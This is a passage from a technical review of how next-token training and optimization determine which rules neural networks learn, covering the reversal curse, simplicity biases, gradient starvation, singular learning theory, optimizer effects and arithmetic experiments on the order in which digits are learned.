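Next-token training can also succeed at path-finding when the graph is in the model's memory instead of the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the links of one fixed graph with up to 50,000 nodes. The models then had to name the first step towards goals whose full paths they had never seen. Accuracy reached 100% on some graphs, even though the researchers trained path-finding on the first step alone, which should be hopeless according to the exponential-search argument. While memorising the links, the models had given nodes on the same path similar internal vectors, so they could find the first step with a single comparison instead of a long search. This shows that the exponential-search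 argument doesn't carry over to facts stored in a model's parameters.

The original failure is therefore real but narrow, and it applies to models that have to answer at once. A model that writes out its working can first trace the path back from the goal, but it has to learn to do so. Frydenlund trained models to list the path's nodes in any order before answering, and they did not learn the backward order on their own. On easier tasks, teacher forcing probably slows learning. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) considers a task in which a model writes two siblings and then their parent. The simpler rule is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But a model that has already seen the first sibling can instead memorize which children go together, which takes many times more data.

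### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Left-to-right training also makes what a model learns depend on the order in which a fact is stated. In a text that reads "A is B", the loss rewards predicting B after A, but nothing in the sentence trains the model to produce A after B. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as the director of a film that doesn't exist. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, the model prompted with the description gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

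Using larger models, adding more data and including other facts in both orders did not help. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent it could name the celebrity in only 33%. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. GPT-4 could reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so it did not lack the necessary logic.

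The failure is mathematically odd because the joint distribution of A and B determines both the probability of A given B and that of B given A. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a failure to learn the same joint distribution when the tokens come in a different order, and attributes it to the next-token objective. A prompt that starts with B never occurs in training for that fact, so the weighted loss above neither rewards nor penalises reversal.

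Later experiments support both halves of that statement. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared next-token training with two methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Next-token models stayed near 0% on reversed facts, while the two fill-in methods reached 86% and 45% on the invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to 0% if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The successful models also seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. A user who saw their correct answers might think the model knew that "A is B" implies "B is A", when it had in effect learned two facts.

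Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the next-token objective and added no reversed facts. They proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, training on forward facts alone leaves the correct reversed answer exactly tied with wrong ones. Adding statements that link each name to itself breaks the tie. They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on forward facts plus statements that carry almost no information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%.

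The method is fragile. Accuracy was near 100% for one-token names but 10% for three-token names. With the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Still, the result is evidence that next-token training does not make reversal impossible. What the model learns in the untrained direction depends on the rest of the data and on the model's inductive bias.

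### Would a perfect predictor learn the true rule?

Defenders of next-token prediction can reply that all these failures are failures of imperfect predictors. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it.

A theorem supports this in a restricted setting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) considers sequences from a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that determine which tokens may come next. A model reproduces the machine's entire language if and only if its next-token predictions are exact. Experiments also support this: *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that transformers trained only on next tokens carried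 internal estimates of the hidden state of the process that generated their data. Those estimates contain information about the whole future of the sequence, not only the next token.

The argument holds only if the training text covers every case where we care about the rule. The toy language and the reversed facts both show that a predictor can be perfect on all the text that occurs and still do anything on other text. A huge and varied training set makes this assumption more reasonable for common kinds of question than for unusual ones.

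The network must also have the capacity to carry out the rule. Among the small transformers trained on brackets, no one-layer model learned nesting. Training must also reach the optimum, or come close enough that the remaining error isn't concentrated in the cases that matter. It doesn't get that close on path-finding, even though the data cover the task and the network can represent the solution. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, so memorising old ones didn't help, and the models still failed the unmodified task. Whether training overcomes this kind of failure depends partly on the order in which the model learns things during gradient descent.

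If all of these assumptions hold, the model's probabilities match the text, including its errors, so "the true rule" can only mean the rule that people's writing follows. Only the outputs have to match, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model produces them.

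## Theory of optimization: why some rules are learned before others

The rule that gradient descent ends with depends on what it can learn early and on whether any training signal remains after that. Gradient descent doesn't compare complete rules and pick the one with the lowest loss. Theorists have identified several mechanisms that cause some rules to be learned before others. They mostly study networks much smaller than a language model, often classifiers with a single yes-or-no answer, because the mathematics is manageable. Most of their results are for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches of examples.

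### From averages to combinations

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) argue in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that a network first uses the low-order statistics of its inputs, a preference they call distributional simplicity bias. A first-order statistic is the average of one input. Second-order statistics, such as covariances, describe how two inputs vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more inputs at once.

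The order of learning can be worked out for a single artificial neuron that has to separate two classes of points, each filling a rectangle. The update to the neuron's weights can be written as a series in powers of those weights. The lowest term contains only the average of each input in each class, so the neuron first turns towards the direction that joins the two class averages. The next term adds the covariances and rotates the neuron towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that uses averages and covariances. Only the third-order term contains fourth-order statistics, which distinguish a rectangle from a round cloud of points with the same averages and covariances, and this term pushes the neuron towards the best boundary. The neuron draws a straight line at every stage, so its function never becomes more complex, but it uses more of the data's structure as training continues.

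For larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They made a fake training set of random images that matched only the averages and covariances of each class. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on these fakes classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. The accuracies matched for about 1,000 steps with more realistic fakes from a generative network, and for about 2,000 with the most realistic fakes. Accuracy in the first 50 steps therefore didn't depend on anything in the real images beyond their averages and covariances.

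In text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single words, pairs and longer runs. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it. For pairs (bigrams), the prediction is a ratio of counts:

$$P(w\mid v)=\frac{\text{count}(v\,w)}{\text{count}(v)}$$

Such a rule is often a shortcut. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a bigram model predicts the next word from "cabinet" alone and so favours "is", but the grammatical rule requires "are".

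Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For words in ordinary sentences absent from the training data, they compared each model's probabilities with n-gram probabilities counted from its training text. The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by pairs, triples and so on up to runs of five words. The order was the same in transformers and in two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. When the three designs were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. A combination of word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

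A high correlation with five-word runs late in training isn't surprising, because five-word statistics approximate real text fairly well and any good predictor will resemble them. It is more informative that the correlations with single words and word pairs fell after peaking, and fell further in larger models, so the models had predicted like a bigram model for a while and then stopped. Two earlier results, both summarised by Biderman and colleagues, fit this account. Belrose and co-authors found that language models first approach low-order statistics and then move away from them, and Chang and Bergen located a small bigram subnetwork that forms early in training.

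Biderman and colleagues also suggest that networks may actually be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that low-order patterns just happen to be the common ones. This is plausible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 single-token frequencies to learn, 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. Every token of training text helps the network learn single-token frequencies, but it can learn about a particular triple only where the triple's first two tokens occur. Frequency could then explain why networks learn shorter n-grams first, without a separate bias towards simplicity.

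### Rules that ignore small changes

A different measure of simplicity applies to Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. The sensitivity of a function is the expected number of positions at which flipping one bit of a random input would change the answer:

$$I[f]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr_x\big(f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. Majority returns 1 if most of the bits are ones, and parity returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. For five bits, flipping one changes the majority only if the other four are two ones and two zeros, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. The sensitivity of majority is therefore 5 × 6/16, or 1.875. Any flip changes the parity, so its sensitivity is 5, the highest possible.

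Transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older recurrent design. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how this tendency affects whether a model trained on strings with errors learns the rule that fits clean strings. They computed each answer from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits at random before showing it to the model.

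Transformers learned some functions despite the noise. With modest noise, the typical transformer learned the majority of three or five relevant bits hidden among 20 to 50 about as well as the noise allowed, and did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also sometimes learned the parity of four bits out of 20, despite its high sensitivity. But parity and odd-sized majority are unusual, because the rule that is best on clean strings is also best on noisy ones. For most functions the two rules differ, and the best rule for noisy strings is usually less sensitive. Peters and colleagues prove this on average for random functions of many bits. The average sensitivity of a random function is half the number of bits. When 20% of the bits are flipped, the best predictor for noisy strings has an average sensitivity of about 34% of the number of bits, according to their formula.

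They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions. The models failed to learn most of the functions, although their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. This doesn't yet show a bias towards simplicity, because the loss on noisy data also favoured the wrong rule.

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues designed a task in which the best rule for noisy strings differs from the true rule. The correct answer is 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones before noise flips 20% of the bits. If two of those bits are ones after the noise, an average of 2.8 were ones before it, and there is a 51.8% chance that three or four were. The best rule for noisy strings therefore answers 1 for two, three or four ones. It is right 62.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the true rule, but its sensitivity is about 2.6 instead of 3.5.

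The transformers settled near the less sensitive rule. LSTMs failed as well, but by memorising the training strings. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' loss,

$$L_{\text{new}} = L-\lambda\, I[\hat f],$$

where $\hat f$ is the function that the model currently computes, so that sensitive functions received a bonus. With $\lambda$ close to 1, most runs moved much closer to the true rule. The network could therefore represent the true rule, and changing its preference was enough to bring it there.

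The bonus worked only for a narrow range of $\lambda$. It also failed on the majority of four bits out of 30, where ties make one answer more common than the other and the best noisy predictor is much more accurate on noisy strings than the true rule. So the bonus could change which of two rules the model learned when they fit the data almost equally well, but not when one fit much better. Even in the trap, the loss slightly favored the wrong rule, which was 0.4 percentage points more accurate, so the bias may not be the only cause. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in ordinary text could similarly keep a language model from learning exact rules such as those of arithmetic. They add that their effects needed high noise rates, which natural text may not have.

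### Stepping stones

Some functions of many inputs are easy to learn because the network can pick them up piece by piece. Write each input as +1 or −1 and compare two functions of three inputs out of a hundred:

$$f_1=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\qquad f_2=x_1x_2x_3$$

If we multiply $f_1$ by $x_1$ and average over random inputs, we get 1, so $x_1$ alone predicts part of the answer and the gradient increases its weight. Once the network uses $x_1$, it needs only one new input to learn the term $x_1x_2$, and then only one more to learn the last term. The second function, $f_2$, is a parity. The product of its answer with any single input or pair of inputs averages to zero, and each input alone has zero mutual information with the answer. Only the right three inputs together give a useful signal, and a hundred inputs contain 161,700 possible triples.

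Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a condition. A function has the property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one input that the earlier terms didn't contain. For two-layer networks, they proved that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for SGD to learn the function from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), they measured how far a function falls short by its leap, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once. The leap of $f_1$ is 1 and that of $f_2$ is 3. They also described how the network spends a long time near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss is still high. The loss then drops quickly as the network finds the next group of inputs, and training slows again near another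 saddle.

Parities are hard to learn, but ordinary networks can learn them. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews earlier work in which such networks learned the parity of $k$ inputs out of $n$ in roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps. For most of that time, the loss curve looked flat while a signal for the right inputs slowly grew inside the network, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning.

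Stepping stones may also be why shorter paths helped Frydenlund's transformers with the path-finding task, but Abbe and colleagues proved their results for Boolean functions and two-layer networks, not for graphs in a prompt.

Paren's own experiments compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels but did poorly on large parities even with plenty of data, whereas the MLPs kept improving as the data grew. When the number of training steps was fixed, giving a transformer more distinct examples could even lower its accuracy, because it learned more slowly. It is hard to tell how much of this contrast comes from the architecture, because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation.

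### How a shortcut starves the expected rule

The order of learning matters mainly because a network that learns a shortcut first may never learn the better rule. With the usual loss functions, the shortcut can remove most of the training signal the network needs to learn that rule.

Consider a yes-or-no question, and suppose that the model's score for the correct answer is the sum of two parts, $s$ from the shortcut and $e$ from the expected rule. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two options, and its derivative with respect to $e$ are

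$$\ell=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(s+e)}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s+e}}$$

Here $e$ is the constant 2.718. The size of the derivative is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Before any learning, both parts of the score are zero and the derivative has size 0.5. If the shortcut alone then contributes a score of 3, the push towards the expected rule falls to 0.047. At a score of 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker than at the start. The expected rule is as accurate as before, but the example has almost no error left for it to correct. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this remaining error the prediction gap and treats it as the origin of the force that one training example exerts on the model's other predictions.

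Examples on which the shortcut fails keep their full force. Suppose the shortcut is right on 95% of the examples, with a score of 3, and wrong on the other 5%, with a score of −3. The derivative on the exceptions is 0.95, and the average over all examples is

$$0.95\times 0.047+0.05\times 0.953\approx 0.093.$$

More than half of the remaining push comes from the 5% of examples that contradict the shortcut. Without them, the average push would be about half as large and would keep shrinking as the shortcut grew stronger. This is why a small number of counterexamples can matter so much, and why a shortcut that is never wrong in training is so persistent.

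*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and derived it in a simplified network, where the more frequent of two features slowed the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes, the same network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

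*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) proves an extreme case of simplicity bias. In its data, one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, and the others need several cuts. A network with one hidden layer comes to rely on the first coordinate alone, while its weights on the others hardly move from their starting values. Using all the coordinates would have left a wider margin between the classes and made the classifier more robust.

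Starvation explains why a shortcut persists once the network has learned it, but not why the network learned it first. The explanation for that must be one of the other mechanisms, or simply that the shortcut's feature is larger or more frequent in the data. Starvation is also weaker when the shortcut leaves many cases undecided. In the earlier example of comparing two numbers, pairs with equal first digits still contribute their full gradient.

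### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the parameters a weight instead of choosing one setting. The weight is the setting's prior probability multiplied by $e^{-nL}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the setting's average loss. A rule's total weight is the sum of the weights of all the settings that implement it. A rule can have the most weight because each of its settings fits the data well, or because very many settings implement it and fit fairly well.

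The free energy of a rule is the negative logarithm of its total weight, so the learner prefers the rule with the lowest free energy. For large $n$, and leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures a rule's complexity by how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we require a better fit. The volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the rule's best shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. With $n$ examples, loss differences of about $1/n$ are detectable, which leaves a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n$. A rule that the network can carry out in many slightly different ways has a low $\lambda$.

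The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the better fit always wins. With less data the simpler rule can win although its loss is higher. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out, this happens as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}}{L_{\text{simple}}-L_{\text{complex}}}$$

We can apply this to comparing four-digit numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each further digit adds 10 to $\lambda$. Using the second digit lowers the loss by 0.069 nats, so the right-hand side is about 144, and the two-digit rule overtakes the one-digit rule at about 1,000 examples. The three-digit rule takes over at about 14,000 examples and the four-digit rule at about 155,000. A Bayesian learner would therefore acquire the digits in order, and with 50,000 examples it would still ignore the last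 digit, even though the full rule fits the data perfectly.

These statements describe a learner that weighs all parameter settings at once. SGD adjusts a single setting, so it can fail to reach a rule with a lower free energy. For example, if a network can represent the parity of three inputs without a very high $\lambda$, a Bayesian learner would adopt the parity after a modest number of examples, because it fits perfectly and every alternative does no better than guessing. SGD has to find the parity first, and its loss may plateau for a very long time before it does. Also, the $n$ in the formula counts examples, while claims about what a network learns "first" usually refer to training steps.

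Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the most probable parameters, and they cite one experiment in which it behaved much as the formula predicts. Carroll and co-authors (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. The models first approached a solution that works for new relationships, with a lower estimated $\lambda$, and then moved to one that memorises the relationships seen in training, with a higher estimated $\lambda$ and a lower training loss. The number of training steps played the role of $n$. In that experiment the simpler solution was also the one that generalised, but nothing in the formula favours rules that people would want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases in which the simpler solution is misaligned.

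### Disagreements about what is simple

Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that networks first learn what is essentially a linear classifier, but did not settle which measure of complexity grows after that. The question is still open. Paren lists definitions based on the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, the frequency of a function's oscillations, the number of parameters needed to learn it, or the length of the shortest program that computes it, and finds no consensus on which to use.

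On some functions these measures flatly contradict each other. The table compares three functions of 101 bits.

| Function | Sensitivity | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 101 bits | about 8 | 1 |
| Parity of two of the bits | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of all 101 bits | 101 | 101 |

The two-bit parity is simpler than the majority when measured by sensitivity but harder when measured by leap, because each bit of the majority gives some evidence about the answer by itself. All three functions also have very short descriptions, so a learner biased toward short programs would easily learn the largest parity, which SGD cannot learn in practice. Like the largest parity, the textbook rules that people expect are often easy to state but depend on every digit of the input.

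Paren thinks the various measures probably agree on most functions that weren't constructed to separate them. Biderman and colleagues are more cautious. They note that spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, is about the shape of the learned function, while distributional simplicity bias is about the statistics of the data, and neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They also mention OpenFold, a network that predicts protein shapes and appears to learn one spatial dimension at a time. This looks like a simplicity bias, but it is unclear which one, or whether any of the theories could have predicted it.

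Simplicity bias can explain why a network learned an unexpected rule only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity before looking at the result, as Peters and colleagues did with sensitivity. If "simple" can mean whatever the network learned first, simplicity bias is compatible with any outcome and so predicts nothing.

### How much depends on the optimizer

Many developers no longer train with plain SGD. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, has been the default for years, and some developers, including those of DeepSeek-V4, have moved to a newer method called Muon. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) asked whether switching optimizers changes the order in which models learn rules.

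The gradient for a layer of weights is a matrix, which can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Plain gradient descent moves far along the strong directions and very little along the weak ones. The optimizer Muon sets all the strengths to about the same value before each step. In a two-layer network without nonlinearities, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, and a pattern of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. With a simplified form of Muon, all the patterns grow at the same rate, and each is fully learned after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes about four times as long to learn the weak pattern as the strong one, while simplified Muon learns the weak pattern in half the time.

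Changing the optimizer can therefore change which rule a network learns, as well as how fast it learns. In one experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position also identified the digit. They then ran a conflict test, using images in which the digit and the pixel disagreed. The network trained with SGD relied more on the digit and the one trained with Muon more on the pixel, although both had seen the same data. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the SGD-trained network came to depend on it and the Muon-trained network did better. SGD favoured whichever feature was stronger in the data, which was not always the pixel, even though a single pixel is simple to describe.

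Learning one thing at a time can also help a network find a rule that several tasks share. In another test, a network had to pass the same four messages from seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD it also handled the other 35 correctly, but with simplified Muon it learned only the 14. In a third test, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon could not.

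This evidence doesn't show that returning to SGD would make language models learn more general rules. The third test, which the model trained with Adam failed, used a squared-error loss and a transformer made only of attention layers. When Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or added feedforward layers, the model trained with SGD also failed on the new step size. Ordinary language models have all three features. Nobody yet knows how to train a large language model stably with plain SGD.

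The result weakens any direct inference from the theory of plain gradient descent to language models. Adam also avoids the saddle points that make gradient descent learn one thing at a time, and a common simplification of Adam behaves exactly like simplified Muon in one linear network. Yet Michaelov and colleagues found that language models learn single words, then pairs, then triples, and the models they studied include the Pythia family, which its developers trained with Adam. Michaelov and colleagues did not compare optimizers, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the n-gram order depends more on how often each pattern occurs in text than on the saddle points of plain gradient descent.

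## Controlled experiments on arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good way to test these theories because researchers can generate all the training data and the textbook procedure is well known. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, multiplication, comparison and sorting, and measured how well the models performed each part of the task, or subskill, throughout training. The models often learned the subskills in reverse order or in parallel. The researchers call this pattern shattered compositionality, especially when half-learned subskills keep interfering with one another.

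### Sums from the highest digit down

The standard model had 10.6 million parameters, and each digit or symbol was a separate token. For addition, it trained on a million sums of four random whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers wrote the answers in two formats. In the plain format, a sum looks like 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. In the reversed format, the same answer is 0471, so the model writes the units digit first.

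The reversed format fits the school procedure, because a model can add the units digits 9, 2, 2 and 7 to get 20, write 0 and carry 2 to the next column. In the plain format it has to begin with the thousands digit, which can depend on every digit in the question. We would therefore expect a model to learn reversed sums faster and to start with the units.

Zhao and colleagues found that in both formats the model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. It also learned more slowly with the reversed format. With plain answers, it learned the tens digit after about 25,000 training steps and the units digit after about 40,000. With reversed answers, the loss stayed on long plateaus between sudden drops, and in one run the last drop came at around 176,000 steps.

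The model's wrong answers were also close to the right ones. Early in training they could be off by hundreds, but the errors were mostly below 100 after about 10,000 steps and below 20 after about 60,000. At each stage they roughly followed a bell curve around zero. The model behaved like an estimator that gradually becomes more precise, even though the cross-entropy loss doesn't reward near misses, since a 6 is as wrong as a 2 when the correct digit is 7.

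The model learned the digits in the same order with other random seeds, with the digits of the input numbers reversed, and with two other arrangements of the answer's digits. In a variant that lets every position attend to all of the text so far, the units digit eventually overtook the tens. The model did worse with two other ways of encoding token positions, one of which was rotary embeddings, a common choice in current language models. With either, it learned the three higher digits in the usual order but had still not learned the units digit after more than two million steps.

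Models learned the digits of the answer in a different order when the researchers trained them to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. They learned the units digit early, while also learning from the highest digit down to the hundreds. Here too, the order did not depend on how the researchers arranged the answer.

### An explanation from mutual information

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by the correlations in the training data. A simple case is the sum of two digits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If we know only that $a$ is 7, every units digit of the sum is still equally likely, because as $b$ runs from 0 to 9, the units digit runs through 7, 8, 9, 0, 1 and so on up to 6. The same holds for any other value of $a$, so the mutual information between $a$ and the units digit is zero.

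The carry is easier to predict. There is a carry if the sum is at least 10, which has a probability of $a/10$. This is zero when $a$ is 0 and 90% when $a$ is 9, with an average of 45%. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the carry $c$ before we know $a$, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

$$I(a;c)=h(0.45)-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{a=0}^{9}h\!\left(\frac{a}{10}\right)\approx 0.993-0.709=0.284\text{ bits}$$

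where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$.

Once we know the carry, $a$ helps predict the units digit. If $a$ is 7 and there is no carry, $b$ must be 0, 1 or 2, so the units digit must be 7, 8 or 9. If there is a carry, the units digit must be between 0 and 6. On average, $a$ provides about 0.424 bits of information about the units digit given the carry. A learner that picks up simple correlations can therefore learn the carry first and use it to learn the units digit, but it has no simple correlation to learn from if it starts with the units digit.

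For sums of four numbers, write the first number as $a_1a_2a_3$ and the answer as $e_0e_1e_2e_3$, and let $c_{i-1}$ be the carry out of column $i$. Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that if all the numbers are uniformly random, then for $i=1,2,3$

$$I(a_1;e_0)>0,\qquad I(a_i;e_j)=0\ \text{ for } j>0,\qquad I(a_i;e_i\mid c_{i-1})>0.$$

The leading input digit helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer, but no single input digit helps to predict any lower digit unless we know a carry. As in the two-digit case, one digit provides no information about the last digit of its column's sum, because the other three digits in the column already make that last digit uniformly random, and adding a fixed number leaves it uniform. Even three of the four digits together provide no information about it. Parity functions present the same obstacle, since a network has to find several inputs at once before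 it gets any useful signal.

The researchers hypothesize that learning the higher digits removes this obstacle one column at a time. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so a model that can predict it has what it needs to start learning the hundreds digit. The carry out of the tens column is harder to infer, because it appears in the answer only after being added to the hundreds column. They calculated that the answer's hundreds digit alone gives no information about how the tens digits are related. But a model that can add the hundreds column could treat whatever is left over as the carry from the tens.

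This may also be why the plain format was faster. During training on plain answers, the correct thousands digit is already in the text when the model predicts the hundreds digit, so the model can read the carry from the text. With reversed answers, the thousands digit comes last, so the model has to compute the carry internally.

Multiplication also fits the account, because the units digit of one factor provides information about the units digit of the product. If that digit is even, the product is even, and if it is zero, the product ends in zero. For two random digits, the mutual information is about 0.68 bits, compared with zero for a sum. A model can therefore start with the units digit of a product without knowing any carry.

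To compare this account with training, Zhao and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions. Each sharp drop in the loss came when this figure reached the corresponding value in the training data. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that learns to predict a digit correctly will reproduce the data's mutual information for that digit, whatever made the digit learnable. The order in which the model learns the digits is better evidence, and experiments that change the training data provide the best evidence.

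### Removing the signal from one digit

If the lower digits depend on the higher ones, corrupting a higher digit should stop the model from learning the lower ones. The researchers tested this by replacing one digit of every training answer with a random digit.

| Digit replaced | Effect with reversed answers | Effect with plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | The model learned none of the lower digits | The model learned none of the lower digits |
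| Hundreds | Tens error stayed above 20%; units never learned | Tens and units learned, about five times more slowly |
| Tens | The model learned all the other digits | Not reported |
| Units | The model learned all the other digits | Not reported |

Random digits also add noise to the gradients, and this noise might have stopped the learning. In a second test, the researchers therefore kept every answer correct but set the loss on the thousands digit to zero, so the model was never trained to predict it. After 800,000 steps of training on reversed answers, the error on each of the three lower digits was still near 90%, which is what guessing would give. When they removed the loss on the hundreds digit instead, the error on the tens and units digits stayed near 90%.

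A child who had never learned to write the thousands digit could still add the units column, but these models could not. This is good evidence that they learn the lower digits by way of the higher ones. However, the dependence is not as strict as the hypothesis suggests. With the tens digit randomized, the model still learned the units, even though it should have had almost no way to detect the carry out of the units column. It may have learned how to add a column from the hundreds and reused that for the units, though the experiment doesn't test this. Conversely, the models with alternative position encodings learned the tens but not the units.

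A rival explanation for the order in multiplication is that models learn digits later when they depend on more input digits. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the models learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the middle ones last. The researchers point out that, ignoring carries, the outermost digits each depend on one pair of input digits, while the middle ones depend on up to four pairs. This explanation fits these models, but not the ones that multiplied by a single digit, where each column depends on at most one pair. It also fails for addition, because the models learned the units digit of a four-number sum last even though it depends on only four input digits, fewer than any other digit of the answer.

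In the same study, removing the spaces between digits sharply reduced accuracy. With spaces, three models got 89%, 80% and 78% of products completely right. Without them, the one model that Satariyan and colleagues trained got 1%. They suggest that the space gives the model a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. The mutual information between the digits is the same in both formats, so it can't explain the difference.

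### Subskills that interfere

In the comparison task from the number example, subskills briefly conflict. A fifth of the pairs in the balanced training set are equal, so the model has to learn when to answer "=". Zhao and colleagues tested it on pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands digit. The model soon learned to compare the thousands digits, but after about 200 steps it got worse at these pairs. By then it was learning to answer "=" when digits matched, and three of the four digits in each pair match. Later in training it got the pairs right again. Accuracy on these pairs rose and fell in the same way with two other random seeds.

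The conflict lasted in sorting, where the model had to put four numbers of three or four digits in order. This requires comparing their lengths first and then their digits from left to right. About 150 steps into training, the model often applied these subskills in the wrong order. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it tended to begin its answer with a 2, as though 2774 were the smallest. On lists built to provoke this mistake, the error rate rose to nearly 80% before falling.

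A stranger mistake persisted to the end of training. The model sometimes combined digits from two numbers in the list to write numbers that were not in it. For instance, it might sort 6589 and 6682 as 6582 and 6689, swapping the last digits. The researchers call these mixing errors.

They then tested whether conflicting digits made such errors more likely. In the list 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, the second digits put 6589 before 6682, but the last digits would reverse them. In the list 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, the second and last digits agree. The model made mixing errors on 6.63% of the conflicting lists and 3.61% of the agreeing ones. Its total error on ordinary test lists was 1.7%. These figures are averages over the last ten checkpoints, which varied by about half a percentage point.

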